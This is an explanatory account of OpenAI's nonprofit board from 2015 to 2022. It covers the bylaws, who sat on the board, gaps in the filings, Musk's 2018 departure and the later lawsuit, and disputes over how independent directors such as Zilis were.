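# OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2015 to 2022

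## How the board was set up and who sat on it

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several other engineers and researchers started it in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with the stated aim of advancing artificial intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity. Altman then ran Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, and Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX. The laboratory's legal entity was OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware corporation with no stock, and its board of directors held all its powers.

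A board matters more in a nonprofit than in an ordinary company, where shareholders elect the directors and can vote them out. OpenAI, Inc. had no shareholders, so the directors chose their fellow directors and successors. This did not change when OpenAI took outside investment. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, Fortune (2023) explained that OpenAI's investors had no say in its governance and little recourse against directors they disagreed with.

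A director is a voting member of the board of OpenAI, Inc. An outside director is one who neither founded OpenAI nor worked for it. An officer, such as a president, secretary or treasurer, runs the organisation day to day under the board and may also be a director. An adviser gives advice but has no vote.

The main way to check who held a seat is the Form 990, the yearly return that tax-exempt organisations file with the US tax authority. It lists everyone who was a director at any time in the year, so two people listed together may not have served at the same time. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects the names and titles from every OpenAI return since 2016, and Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* reproduces much of the 2018 return. The form also gives the number of "independent" directors, but independence here depends on pay and business dealings with the organisation, so a founder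 who draws no salary can count as independent.

From 2019 the board also controlled a business. That March, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership that employed most of the staff and could raise money from investors. The partnership capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first round, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts.

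### From a five-person plan to the first board

Altman first outlined a governing body in an email to Musk on 24 June 2015. The email became public through Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit that went to a jury in 2026, and is included in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*. Altman wanted to start with five people: Musk, himself, Bill Gates of Microsoft, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that required when it was not obvious. Altman wrote that whoever ran the research team "probably shouldn't be on the governance board". Musk replied, "Agree on all".

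The original plan was for a small group of wealthy people to oversee the laboratory, and for its manager not to sit on the board. Very little of this plan was carried out. Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz never took seats, and Altman kept his after he became chief executive.

In October Altman proposed a different arrangement, a separate "Safety Board". According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), he suggested that he and Musk be its first two members, with perhaps three more to follow over the next year. He called it the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. Musk replied that governance was critical and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

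By 20 November, Altman was planning a Delaware nonprofit, for the moment called YC AI, with three directors: Musk, himself and Sutskever, who was to lead the research. They would announce that they meant to elect two outsiders by majority vote. *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* shows that Altman also promised a safety rule. The bylaws would now require the ordinary board's consent before the release of "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to that rule. In his reply, Musk objected to the tie with Y Combinator and to the way the plan paid people, and suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit. He did not comment on the safety rule.

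The first board was smaller than any of those planned. Loeber pieced together its history in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* in November 2023, using archived web pages, LinkedIn profiles and tax filings. Citing Altman's interview with Vanity Fair, he lists Altman and Musk as the only two directors at the launch on 11 December 2015. They were also co-chairs. Chris Clark, who became chief operating officer, soon held a third seat. Sutskever came as research director, apparently without a vote at first, and no outsider joined the board until 2017.

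### The bylaws of January 2016

OpenAI's first bylaws took effect on 4 January 2016. They are public because California requires charities to file their founding documents with its attorney general, and OpenAI attached them to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017).

The bylaws do not contain the promised safety clause, and nothing in their eleven pages concerns dangerous technology or its release. The board had general authority over everything the corporation did, so it could have forbidden a release. Altman's clause would instead have required staff to get the board's approval first. The bylaws do require the board to review and approve some other matters, such as the pay of the chief executive and the treasurer. The certificate of incorporation, which Jonathan Levy had signed on 8 December 2015, if anything favours release, since it commits the corporation to "seek to open source technology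 for the public benefit when applicable".

The board could have between one and seven directors. The corporation's only "members" were its directors, whereas in many nonprofits the members are a wider body of supporters with a vote. Directors became members when they were elected and stopped being members as soon as they left the board. Only the members could elect or remove directors, set the number of directors within the limits, or amend the bylaws. Elections were annual, and a director whose term had run out stayed on until the members chose a successor.

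The same people served as both directors and members, but the two roles had different voting rules. As directors, they could make a decision without a meeting only if all of them consented in writing. As members, they needed only enough signatures to pass the vote at a full meeting, and the bylaws let them sign "without prior notice". The members could also remove a director "with or without cause", so a majority could dismiss a colleague in writing without telling that person beforehand. If they had needed to act as the board to do this without a meeting, the director could have blocked the removal by refusing to sign.

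The certificate of incorporation provides that the corporation "shall not have any members", which contradicts the bylaws. This matters because the bylaws let the board, as distinct from the members, remove a director only where the certificate allows it, and the certificate does not mention removal. OpenAI's tax filings are consistent with the certificate. Its 2020 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* reports that the organisation had no members, though whoever filled in the form may have taken the question to be about members other than the directors.

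At the end of 2022 the board had nine directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The six outsiders were Reid Hoffman, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Shivon Zilis, Will Hurd and Helen Toner. The summary page of OpenAI's *Form 990* for that year also lists nine voting members, six of them independent under the tax form's definition. Under the 2016 rules, removal took a majority of the directors, so five of the six outsiders could have removed Altman, or all three insiders, without any employee's signature. If the three insiders voted together, they needed two outsiders to reach a majority. The support of two outsiders was also enough to protect them from removal, because only four directors would be left to vote against them. Ordinary business at a meeting needed fewer votes, because five directors made a quorum and three of those five could carry a motion, but a meeting required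 at least 48 hours' notice.

It is less certain that exactly these rules applied in 2022, because the bylaws then in force are not among the published filings. The available evidence points to a simple majority. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a trade newsletter's account of documents from the trial, reports that in October 2025 OpenAI introduced a two-thirds vote for firing the chief executive, where a majority of the nonprofit's board had been enough before. That rule concerns the chief executive's job, not a seat on the board. But in November 2023, after three departures had cut the board to six, Altman and Brockman both lost their seats, and the four directors who remained, D'Angelo, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, made up the smallest possible majority of the six.

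### The directors, 2015 to 2022

Thirteen people held a seat on the board before the end of 2022. The years in the table's fourth column come from the tax returns that ProPublica collects. Most of the exact dates come from Loeber, and several of those are based on the directors' own LinkedIn profiles.

| Director | Joined | Left | Form 990s listing a board seat | Source for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
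| Elon Musk, co-founder | December 2015 | 21 February 2018 | 2016–2018 | Loeber (joined); ProPublica (left) |
| Sam Altman, co-founder | December 2015 | Still serving | 2016–2022 | Loeber |
| Chris Clark, chief operating officer | By the end of 2016 | By early 2018, day unknown | 2016, 2017 | ProPublica; Loeber |
| Holden Karnofsky, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy | March 2017 | Autumn 2021 | 2017–2021 | Loeber |
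| Greg Brockman, co-founder | By the end of 2017 | Still serving | 2017–2022 | ProPublica |
| Ilya Sutskever, co-founder | By the end of 2017 | Still serving | 2017–2022, as "Research Dir." until 2021 | Loeber |
| Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn | March 2018 | Still serving | 2019–2022 | Loeber |
| Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora | 24 April 2018 | Still serving | 2018–2022 | Loeber |
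| Sue Yoon, formerly of the venture firm First Round | September 2018 | November 2019 | 2018, 2019 | Loeber |
| Tasha McCauley, technology executive | 2018, day unknown | Still serving | 2018–2022 | ProPublica |
| Shivon Zilis, an aide to Musk | March 2019 or 2020 | Still serving | 2020–2022 | OpenAI; ProPublica |
| Will Hurd, former congressman | 3 May 2021 | Still serving | 2021, 2022 | Loeber |
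| Helen Toner, of Georgetown University | 8 September 2021 | Still serving | 2021, 2022 | Loeber |

"Still serving" means serving at the end of 2022; Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left during 2023. Musk said he was leaving to avoid a conflict with Tesla's own work on AI, but others dispute this. Loeber dates Musk's departure to 20 February 2018, a day before the date in the return. Karnofsky and Toner may have overlapped for some weeks in 2021; if so, the board briefly had ten directors.

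### Where the records conflict

The board's membership is least clear in its earliest years. In the California form, which the state received in August 2017, OpenAI named Clark, Musk and Altman as directors and listed Jonathan Levy only as secretary and treasurer. But ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption referred to four founding directors. Siviq's copy of the 2016 return lists five voting members, but has the "director" box ticked for four people and gives only three people titles that put them on the board. The fourth founding director could be Levy, who incorporated OpenAI and whom Loeber lists with a question mark, or Sutskever, whom Altman had wanted on the board in November 2015. Levy is not in the table because no filing gives him the title of director.

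The California form also omits Karnofsky, who had joined in March 2017, according to Loeber. The omission may only reflect late paperwork. The charity received its first assets in January 2016 and should have registered within thirty days, but the latest event the form mentions is from November 2016. OpenAI could have filled it in before Karnofsky joined.

Hoffman's absence from the 2018 return is harder to explain. His LinkedIn profile gives March 2018 as the date he joined, and OpenAI's post of March 2019 lists him as a director. Siviq's version of the 2018 return gives the number of voting members as eight, but only seven of the people it lists were still directors in December. The eighth could be Hoffman, or it could be Musk, who is on the list and may have been counted by mistake after resigning in February. The count therefore doesn't establish when Hoffman joined, and his own date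 remains the best available.

Sources conflict on when Zilis joined the board. OpenAI's post of 11 March 2019 announcing OpenAI LP named her among the directors who were not employees, in a list that a footnote dates to that day. But Loeber found that OpenAI's new homepage, on the same day, listed Yoon and not Zilis. The 2019 return also lists Yoon without Zilis, who first appears in the 2020 return, where Yoon is absent. Most of this evidence points to 2020, but an error in the post would be surprising. According to The Verge's description of the trial exhibits, Altman copied Zilis when he emailed the draft to Musk, and she followed up on its wording about Musk's departure. She might have agreed to join by then and taken the seat only after Yoon left, but no document in the record confirms this.

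The 2016 bylaws allowed at most seven directors, but OpenAI had eight by the end of 2020, and its return for that year names all eight as voting members. The board had already reached eight by March 2019 if OpenAI's own post is right, and had passed seven by the end of 2018 if Hoffman did join in March of that year. To exceed seven lawfully, the members had to amend the bylaws, which a majority of them could do. No such amendment has turned up, and OpenAI reported no significant changes to its governing documents in its returns for 2016, 2018 and 2020.

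An unpublished amendment still seems more likely than a board that overlooked its own limit for years. OpenAI evidently rewrote at least one founding document, its certificate of incorporation, which exists in two versions dated 8 December 2015. The version The Verge describes from the trial gives the purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. The version OpenAI filed in California mentions only funding research, development and distribution of AI technology. If the members revised the bylaws around the time of that rewrite, they could have raised the limit then.

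## Why Elon Musk left the board in 2018

Musk was OpenAI's largest donor as well as a director. When he left in February 2018, OpenAI said that Tesla was doing more AI work and that staying on the board might eventually give him a conflict of interest. The explanation was plausible, because Tesla was developing self-driving cars and competing with OpenAI for researchers. Musk had already recruited the researcher Andrej Karpathy from OpenAI to Tesla, and a director in that position could not easily put OpenAI first.

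OpenAI now gives a different reason. In a timeline published with emails, OpenAI (2024) says that Musk agreed to a for-profit company in 2017, demanded control of it and "walked away" when he did not get it. Altman and Brockman, whom Musk sued along with the company, agree. They say that they refused his terms because no single person should control AGI, and that he left because he did not believe OpenAI could raise enough money to compete.

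Musk claims, according to Law360, that OpenAI's leaders induced him to donate $38 million to a charity by falsely promising that it would remain a nonprofit. Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he wrote on X on the eve of the trial that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity". He has a serious case, because he told his co-founders in writing that he would stop giving unless they committed to staying, and Brockman's private notes from a few weeks later show that they still wanted a for-profit. If Musk is right, he gave up his vote without knowing what the others intended.

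### The talks of 2017

The dispute grew out of the cost of computing. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that a competitive laboratory now needed a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before, because researchers had learned to run a single experiment across hundreds of chips. In July Sutskever asked to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000.

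Donors could have paid for the first step. Sutskever estimated that the chips would cost no more than $12 million, and that running them over the next year would cost $5–6 million. But he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, and he estimated that the hardware needed to build AGI could cost up to $10 billion.

By then the founders were discussing a new structure. On 13 July Brockman told Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk sent them an article about China's AI plans as "maybe another reason to change course", and Brockman proposed a for-profit company for research and hardware, starting in 2018. On 11 August OpenAI's software beat the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk wrote that it was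 "time to make the next step".

They found it harder to agree on who would run the company. In late August Brockman and Sutskever discussed their concerns with Zilis. She told Musk that they might let him have nearly full control at first if he spent five to ten hours a week on the work. But they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that nobody would have absolute control of AGI, with power spread more widely after two or three years. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to start their own company.

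Musk kept negotiating. Messages between Zilis and Brockman on 4 September described his demand for 50 to 60 per cent of the shares as "fairly non-negotiable". According to OpenAI, he also said he would need to be chief executive, and told the others on a call that he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

On 13 September Musk set out his plan for the board. He would own most of the first round of preferred shares, whose holders would appoint four directors. Holders of common stock would elect three, in practice Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. With four of the seven seats, Musk wrote, he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but this would "change quickly". As investors and independent directors joined, the board would grow to twelve people and probably sixteen. His four seats would then carry a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

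The plan's rule for adding directors was flawed. All but one of the existing directors had to approve each new director, so any two could block an appointment. If Musk's four appointees voted together, they could outvote the three founders while the board had seven members, and they could keep it at seven by rejecting every candidate. The founders could also reject candidates, but that would only have preserved Musk's majority. He would therefore have lost control only if he was still willing to give it up when new directors were proposed.

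Two days later Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's wealth, registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. It was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose. The founders called this a "b-corp".

Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted the proposed structure, but on 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. They said the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that although he denied wanting this, the negotiation had shown how much control mattered to him. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. Musk also feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship. Brockman and Sutskever shared that fear, and thought it was a bad idea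 to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose.

The same email criticized Altman. Its two writers credited him with standing his ground against Musk, but said they had not been able to "fully trust your judgments". They did not understand why he cared so much about the title of chief executive, and said his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control. Altman had resisted Musk's demands, and OpenAI's timeline now presents the refusal as a joint stand against Musk, but the two writers had doubts about both men.

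Musk replied within ten minutes that they could either go off on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would give no more money without "a firm commitment to stay". Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with it, and knew they would have to guarantee not to leave to do something else.

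She also passed on Altman's remark that "Holden", presumably Karnofsky, was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might offer more money if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Karnofsky was then the only outside director, and the released emails contain little else about his view of the talks.

### From the breakdown to the resignation

The next argument was over the terms of that commitment. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that Musk wanted two more seats on the nonprofit's board, a promise that they would not quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit colleagues away. By the same account, they considered these terms but never agreed to them. The 2017 tax return lists six directors, so two more seats would have given Musk three votes out of eight, or a larger share if some of the six were not serving at the time.

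Musk then argued for merging OpenAI into Tesla. OpenAI says that he offered an immediate budget of a billion dollars, which would then increase exponentially, but that the team did not want to work at Tesla.

Brockman kept a journal, which Musk's lawyers later obtained through the lawsuit. In his notes of 6 November 2017, Brockman recorded Altman saying he would like Musk to stay on the board and "not go to war". After a breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote, "we truly want the b-corp". He could not see how to turn OpenAI into a for-profit "without a very nasty fight", and added, "the true answer is that we want him out".

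OpenAI confirms that Brockman and Sutskever privately considered removing Musk from the board. The 2016 bylaws required only a majority, which meant four signatures if all six directors were in place, so they needed two more from among Altman, Clark and Karnofsky. They did not go ahead. According to the journal, Sutskever felt that they "morally should not be kicking elon out" and should try to make the nonprofit work.

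Brockman also took notes on a meeting with Musk, who complained that he had not expected to provide 70 per cent of the cash and predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the figure of $10 billion. But Musk told them to try, and offered to take a lesser title if that would help to bring in others. Brockman thought the meeting could not have gone better. He wrote that it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without Musk.

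Over the winter they considered raising the $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a sale of newly created digital tokens. OpenAI says that the offering would have involved a for-profit subsidiary and that Musk agreed to it in mid-January 2018. By 31 January he had turned against it. He wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that the only remedies he could see were a major expansion of OpenAI, of Tesla's AI work, or perhaps of both. He said expanding OpenAI would take much larger donations and "highly credible people joining our board", because "the current board situation is very weak". If nothing changed, his involvement would "drop to near zero" and he would publicly reduce his association.

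According to OpenAI's timeline, Musk believed that January that OpenAI was certain to fail "unless we merged into Tesla", which is a stronger claim than he makes in this email. There is better evidence from the next day, when Musk forwarded Sutskever and Brockman a message from Karpathy. Karpathy thought OpenAI's most promising option was to attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". Musk commented that Karpathy was "exactly right" and that no other path had even a hope of rivalling Google.

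Musk said goodbye to the staff on 20 February. According to OpenAI, he encouraged them to pursue their own path to raising billions and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. On 25 March, however, Zilis reminded him that he was "still technically on the board" and suggested that he send Altman a one-line resignation effective 20 February. His departure is usually dated to the farewell, but he legally remained a director for at least another month.

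OpenAI's original explanation was therefore true but incomplete. Musk did plan to pursue advanced AI at Tesla, which would have been a conflict of interest for any director. But he turned to Tesla after failing to agree with the others on control of OpenAI and losing confidence that it could raise enough money without Tesla.

### Where the accounts part

Both sides chose which parts of the record to make public. Musk's lawyers quoted short fragments of the journal in a court filing, and OpenAI responded with longer passages that also had cuts. Law360 reported that in February 2026 OpenAI urged a New York judge not to give the journal to authors and newspapers suing the company over copyright, calling their demand a "severe invasion of privacy".

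The company Birchall registered, the demand for majority equity and the notes of a September 2017 call show that Musk favoured a for-profit that month. In the notes, which OpenAI published, he asks how to "transition from non-profit" to something philanthropic that was also "B-corp or C-corp or something". Musk's lawyers left out that part when they quoted him calling OpenAI an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" to show that he wanted it to remain a charity at heart.

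OpenAI overstates when it says that Musk had agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today". The nonprofit now controls the company, but on the call Musk said only that it "should still exist in some form", and nobody proposed putting it in charge. His complaint also depends more on what the others told him after 20 September, once he had made his funding conditional on OpenAI staying a nonprofit, than on what he wanted before then.

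None of the released documents contains a promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit forever, and OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies making one. Musk did receive assurances, directly from Altman and through Zilis from Brockman and Sutskever. As late as 31 January 2018, Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI must "try our best to remain a non-profit" to keep the moral high ground. But in the same email, Brockman said there was a "very large appetite" for investment, as opposed to donations, and that Altman was working on a new fundraising structure.

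Brockman's journal contains evidence for both sides. He wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they were setting up a b-corp three months later "then it was a lie". He seems to have been avoiding a promise he might break, which is how OpenAI reads the entry. It is harder to explain away the line in which he expected a fight where Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting the for-profit, only without him. OpenAI replies that this preference was no secret and that Musk's co-founders had shared their thinking with him and his staff, but its post quotes no message in which they told him so. On this evidence, Musk has a better case that his co-founders were not candid with him in late 2017 than that they broke a definite promise.

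The evidence that he resigned freely is stronger. Brockman wanted him gone, but no released document shows a vote, a threat of one or a request that he leave. Musk himself threatened to withdraw three weeks before he did. He also stayed on good terms with OpenAI for some time. In April 2018 Altman sent him a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the organisation's principles, and he replied that it sounded fine. But he left after the others refused him majority equity, extra board seats and a merger with Tesla, so OpenAI has good grounds for saying that control was part of the reason. In his own emails from that winter, he wrote more about money and Google's lead.

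### The trial and the verdict

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024 and filed a new case in federal court that August. In January 2026, a federal judge refused OpenAI's request to decide the false-promise claims without a trial, Law360 reported. Musk was the first witness when the trial opened in Oakland on 28 April, according to Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman*. He sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages. He also wanted Altman off the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

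Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman on 18 May because he had sued too late. The nine jurors deliberated for about two hours, OPB reported. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. A jury had to hear the question of the deadline because the two sides disagreed about the facts, as the reporter Gerrit De Vynck explained in PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

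Musk had learned of OpenAI's plans early. In March 2018 Zilis told him that Altman was considering a way for large companies to invest with their returns capped at 50 times the investment. A year later Altman sent him a draft of the announcement of OpenAI LP. According to OpenAI, Musk's only feedback was a request to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit. But in October 2022, after he saw a report valuing the company at $20 billion, he called OpenAI's course "a bait and switch" in a message to Altman.

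The court never decided whether Altman and Brockman had misled Musk. The verdict form shows that the jury answered only questions about the time limit for suing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The legal scholars Murray and Andhov also note in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026) that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding mission. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the lawsuit was simply the work of a competitor who had not got his way, Local News Matters reported.

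The Decoder reports that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but no report that he has filed the appeal has turned up. His prospects look poor. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, the law professor Shubha Ghosh says that appeals over a missed deadline are possible only in very rare circumstances, because the deadline is usually a clear rule.

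## How outside directors were recruited and how independent they were

When Musk left, Holden Karnofsky was the only outside director. By the end of 2022 there were six, and eight people in all had served as outside directors. The record shows how OpenAI recruited two of them, Karnofsky and Shivon Zilis, but not how it recruited the others. From 2019, OpenAI had a public test of independence based on directors' financial stakes in OpenAI's own partnership. Most later disputes were about ties this test did not cover.

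### Karnofsky and the Open Philanthropy grant

Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker that funded work on global catastrophic risks. OpenAI approached it about money for safety research, and it proposed a partnership, which it announced in March 2017 (Open Philanthropy, 2017). OpenAI would get $30 million in general support, at $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Each year's instalment equalled about 30 per cent of OpenAI's 2017 contributions, which were $33.2 million according to the tax returns that ProPublica collects.

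Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from its partnership with OpenAI than from anything its money funded. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week to argue for basic research, the study of future policy problems and work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

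The announcement also disclosed personal ties between Karnofsky, who was joining the board, and two OpenAI researchers. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy planned to check each year whether the partnership had changed anything at OpenAI, with a fuller review after three years. No published review has turned up, so it is hard to judge how much influence Karnofsky had. The grant did not give Open Philanthropy a permanent right to the seat. OpenAI stated in its 2020 tax return that nobody outside the board could appoint directors. Karnofsky stayed on for more than a year after the three-year funding was due to end.

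### The recruits of 2018 to 2021

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, joined the board next, in March 2018. Loeber found no announcement of his appointment, and no source explains who invited him or what he was meant to contribute. He soon had a financial connection to the business through his charitable foundation, which OpenAI named in March 2019 as one of the first investors in OpenAI LP.

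Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora and had been Facebook's chief technology officer, joined that April. OpenAI had said when Musk left that it would soon add another director. No source names who proposed D'Angelo. Quora later built Poe, a chatbot platform that used OpenAI's technology and competed with OpenAI. Loeber thought D'Angelo should have resigned when he began working on Poe.

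OpenAI did not announce Sue Yoon's appointment either, and no source explains why it chose her. She had been an entrepreneur-in-residence at the venture firm First Round. According to Loeber, she began leading robotics projects at Google within months of joining the board in September 2018. If so, she probably worked for OpenAI's largest rival while still a director, months after OpenAI had cited a possible conflict with Tesla to explain Musk's exit.

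Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined the board in November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice's (2026) report on her testimony in Musk v. Altman. Loeber looked for an account of how she was chosen and found none. McCauley testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit, which she believed was "structured to resist pressure from investors".

Zilis had advised OpenAI since 2016. Brockman had offered her the job of chief operating officer, but she did not think OpenAI, which had no products yet, needed one. She offered ten hours a week of unpaid advice instead. She told the court that Altman later invited her onto the board and that she joined in 2020, Local News Matters reported. Her account supports the tax returns over OpenAI's post, which placed her on the board in March 2019.

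OpenAI emphasized policy expertise when it announced the two directors who joined in 2021. When OpenAI (2021) announced Will Hurd's appointment in May, it said that its goal required expertise in public policy as well as technology. Hurd had been a CIA officer and then a Republican congressman. In September, OpenAI (2021) described Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as an expert on AI policy and global AI strategy. Brockman praised her thinking about long-term risks.

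Neither announcement named the person who proposed the new director. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked Toner as his successor, because she had once worked at Open Philanthropy and he left the board within weeks of her arrival. That is plausible, but Karnofsky would still have needed the other directors' votes.

### What OpenAI's test covered

OpenAI judged directors' independence by whether they had stakes in OpenAI LP. Under a rule of March 2019, only a minority of directors could have stakes, and those who did could not vote on conflicts of interest. OpenAI also published which directors were employees. With eight directors, at most three could have stakes, which left at least five to vote on a conflict. OpenAI did not explain whether an investment by a director's foundation counted as a stake. If the investment by Hoffman's foundation counted, at least one of the three employees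 on the board could not have a stake.

The rule was meant for decisions such as transferring the charity's assets to the partnership. Investors benefit at the charity's expense if the partnership gives less in return, so directors with stakes should let the others decide whether the terms are fair. OpenAI's 2020 return, which it also had to file in California, reports such a transfer. In a note that Siviq reproduces, OpenAI said it had contributed assets to OpenAI LP and had no written policy on joint ventures, but had taken "extensive steps" to protect its charitable status. OpenAI controlled the partnership's general partner, the entity that runs it. The partnership agreement put the charitable purpose ahead of profit, and contracts with the nonprofit had to be at arm's length or better for the nonprofit.

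These safeguards depended on the directors using their control, and the note does not show how they did so. It omits the value of the assets and the names of the directors who approved the transfer, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether anyone with a stake recused themselves.

The rule also didn't cover fees. In 2020 the nonprofit paid Zilis $200,000. Its tax return listed her as working ten hours a week, compared with three for each of the other outside directors. The return counted four of the eight directors as independent under the tax form's definition. Five directors were outsiders, and Zilis was the only one of them with reported pay, so she was almost certainly the one not counted as independent.

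In 2021 she received $100,000 and Hurd $67,433 from a related organisation. The return does not identify the payer, but it lists OpenAI LP as a related organisation. Hurd joined in May, so his payment was equivalent to roughly $100,000 a year, the same rate as hers. Each received $75,000 in 2022. The other outside directors received nothing in any of these years.

Directors can accept reasonable pay for board service and still count as independent on the tax form. OpenAI evidently treated the 2022 payments this way, because it counted all six outside directors as independent that year. Such fees are common in business, but if OpenAI LP paid them, two of the directors overseeing the business were also earning income from it.

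### The dispute over Zilis

Zilis worked for Musk at Tesla and Neuralink, and he described her in court as a senior adviser and "chief of staff". During the 2017 talks, she carried messages between him and the other founders, who she said were "kind of bad at speaking to each other sometimes".

Zilis kept doing so after Musk left. In February 2018 she texted him to ask whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI to "keep info flowing" or start distancing herself. She added that the "trust game is about to get tricky". Musk told her to stay close and said he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*. Zilis testified that she had been trying to find out whether he still wanted to be involved.

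Altman and Brockman knew that Shivon Zilis worked for Musk when she joined the board. They did not learn until July 2022 that he was the father of her children, the first of whom were born in 2021, because she and Musk had agreed to keep it confidential. She told them after a news outlet told her it was about to publish the story. The board then considered whether she should stay, and kept her.

Brockman testified that other directors had wanted Zilis removed, but that he and Altman voted for her to stay. "We trusted her to keep the [Musk] conflict under control," he said. Their two votes alone could not have kept her on the board, because the 2016 bylaws required the votes of five of the nine directors to remove one. At least two of the six directors besides Altman, Brockman and Zilis must also have declined to vote against her.

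At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers presented Shivon Zilis as Musk's informant, citing messages that seemed to show her updating him on OpenAI's decisions after he had left, as OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reported. They also alleged that, while she was a director, she knew before the public did that he was planning a rival company, according to Gold's CNN article *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness*.

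Asked whether passing information to Musk was part of her job while she was on the board, Zilis said, "Certainly not." She testified that she did not discuss her board work with him and that her allegiance was to the best outcome of AI for humanity.

She sent the most damaging message, the text about keeping information flowing, about two years before she joined the board. It shows that she was willing to pass information to Musk, but it doesn't show that she told him about the board's business. Her votes to approve multibillion-dollar deals with Microsoft in 2021 and 2023 count in her favour, as Musk later based much of his lawsuit on the second deal.

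She is not a neutral witness, however, because she was Musk's co-plaintiff until she withdrew before the trial. OpenAI's complaint is also weakened because Altman recruited her knowing whom she worked for, and he and Brockman kept her on the board after learning the rest. Her case shows that a director could pass an independence test based on stakes in OpenAI LP while working for Musk, who had wanted control of OpenAI and went on to compete with it.

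### The charge of an effective altruist bloc

Critics also saw Karnofsky, Toner and McCauley as a bloc tied to effective altruism, a movement that directs money and careers by their estimated impact. Open Philanthropy was one of the movement's leading funders. Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* also links McCauley to the movement.

Loeber made the most specific version of the charge in November 2023, the day after Altman was fired. Toner and McCauley both sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy had mostly funded. Another of the six worked for Open Philanthropy. Loeber argued that the two directors would vote together too predictably to count as independent. He also saw a hint of a corporate conflict of interest, because Karnofsky's wife had helped found Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.

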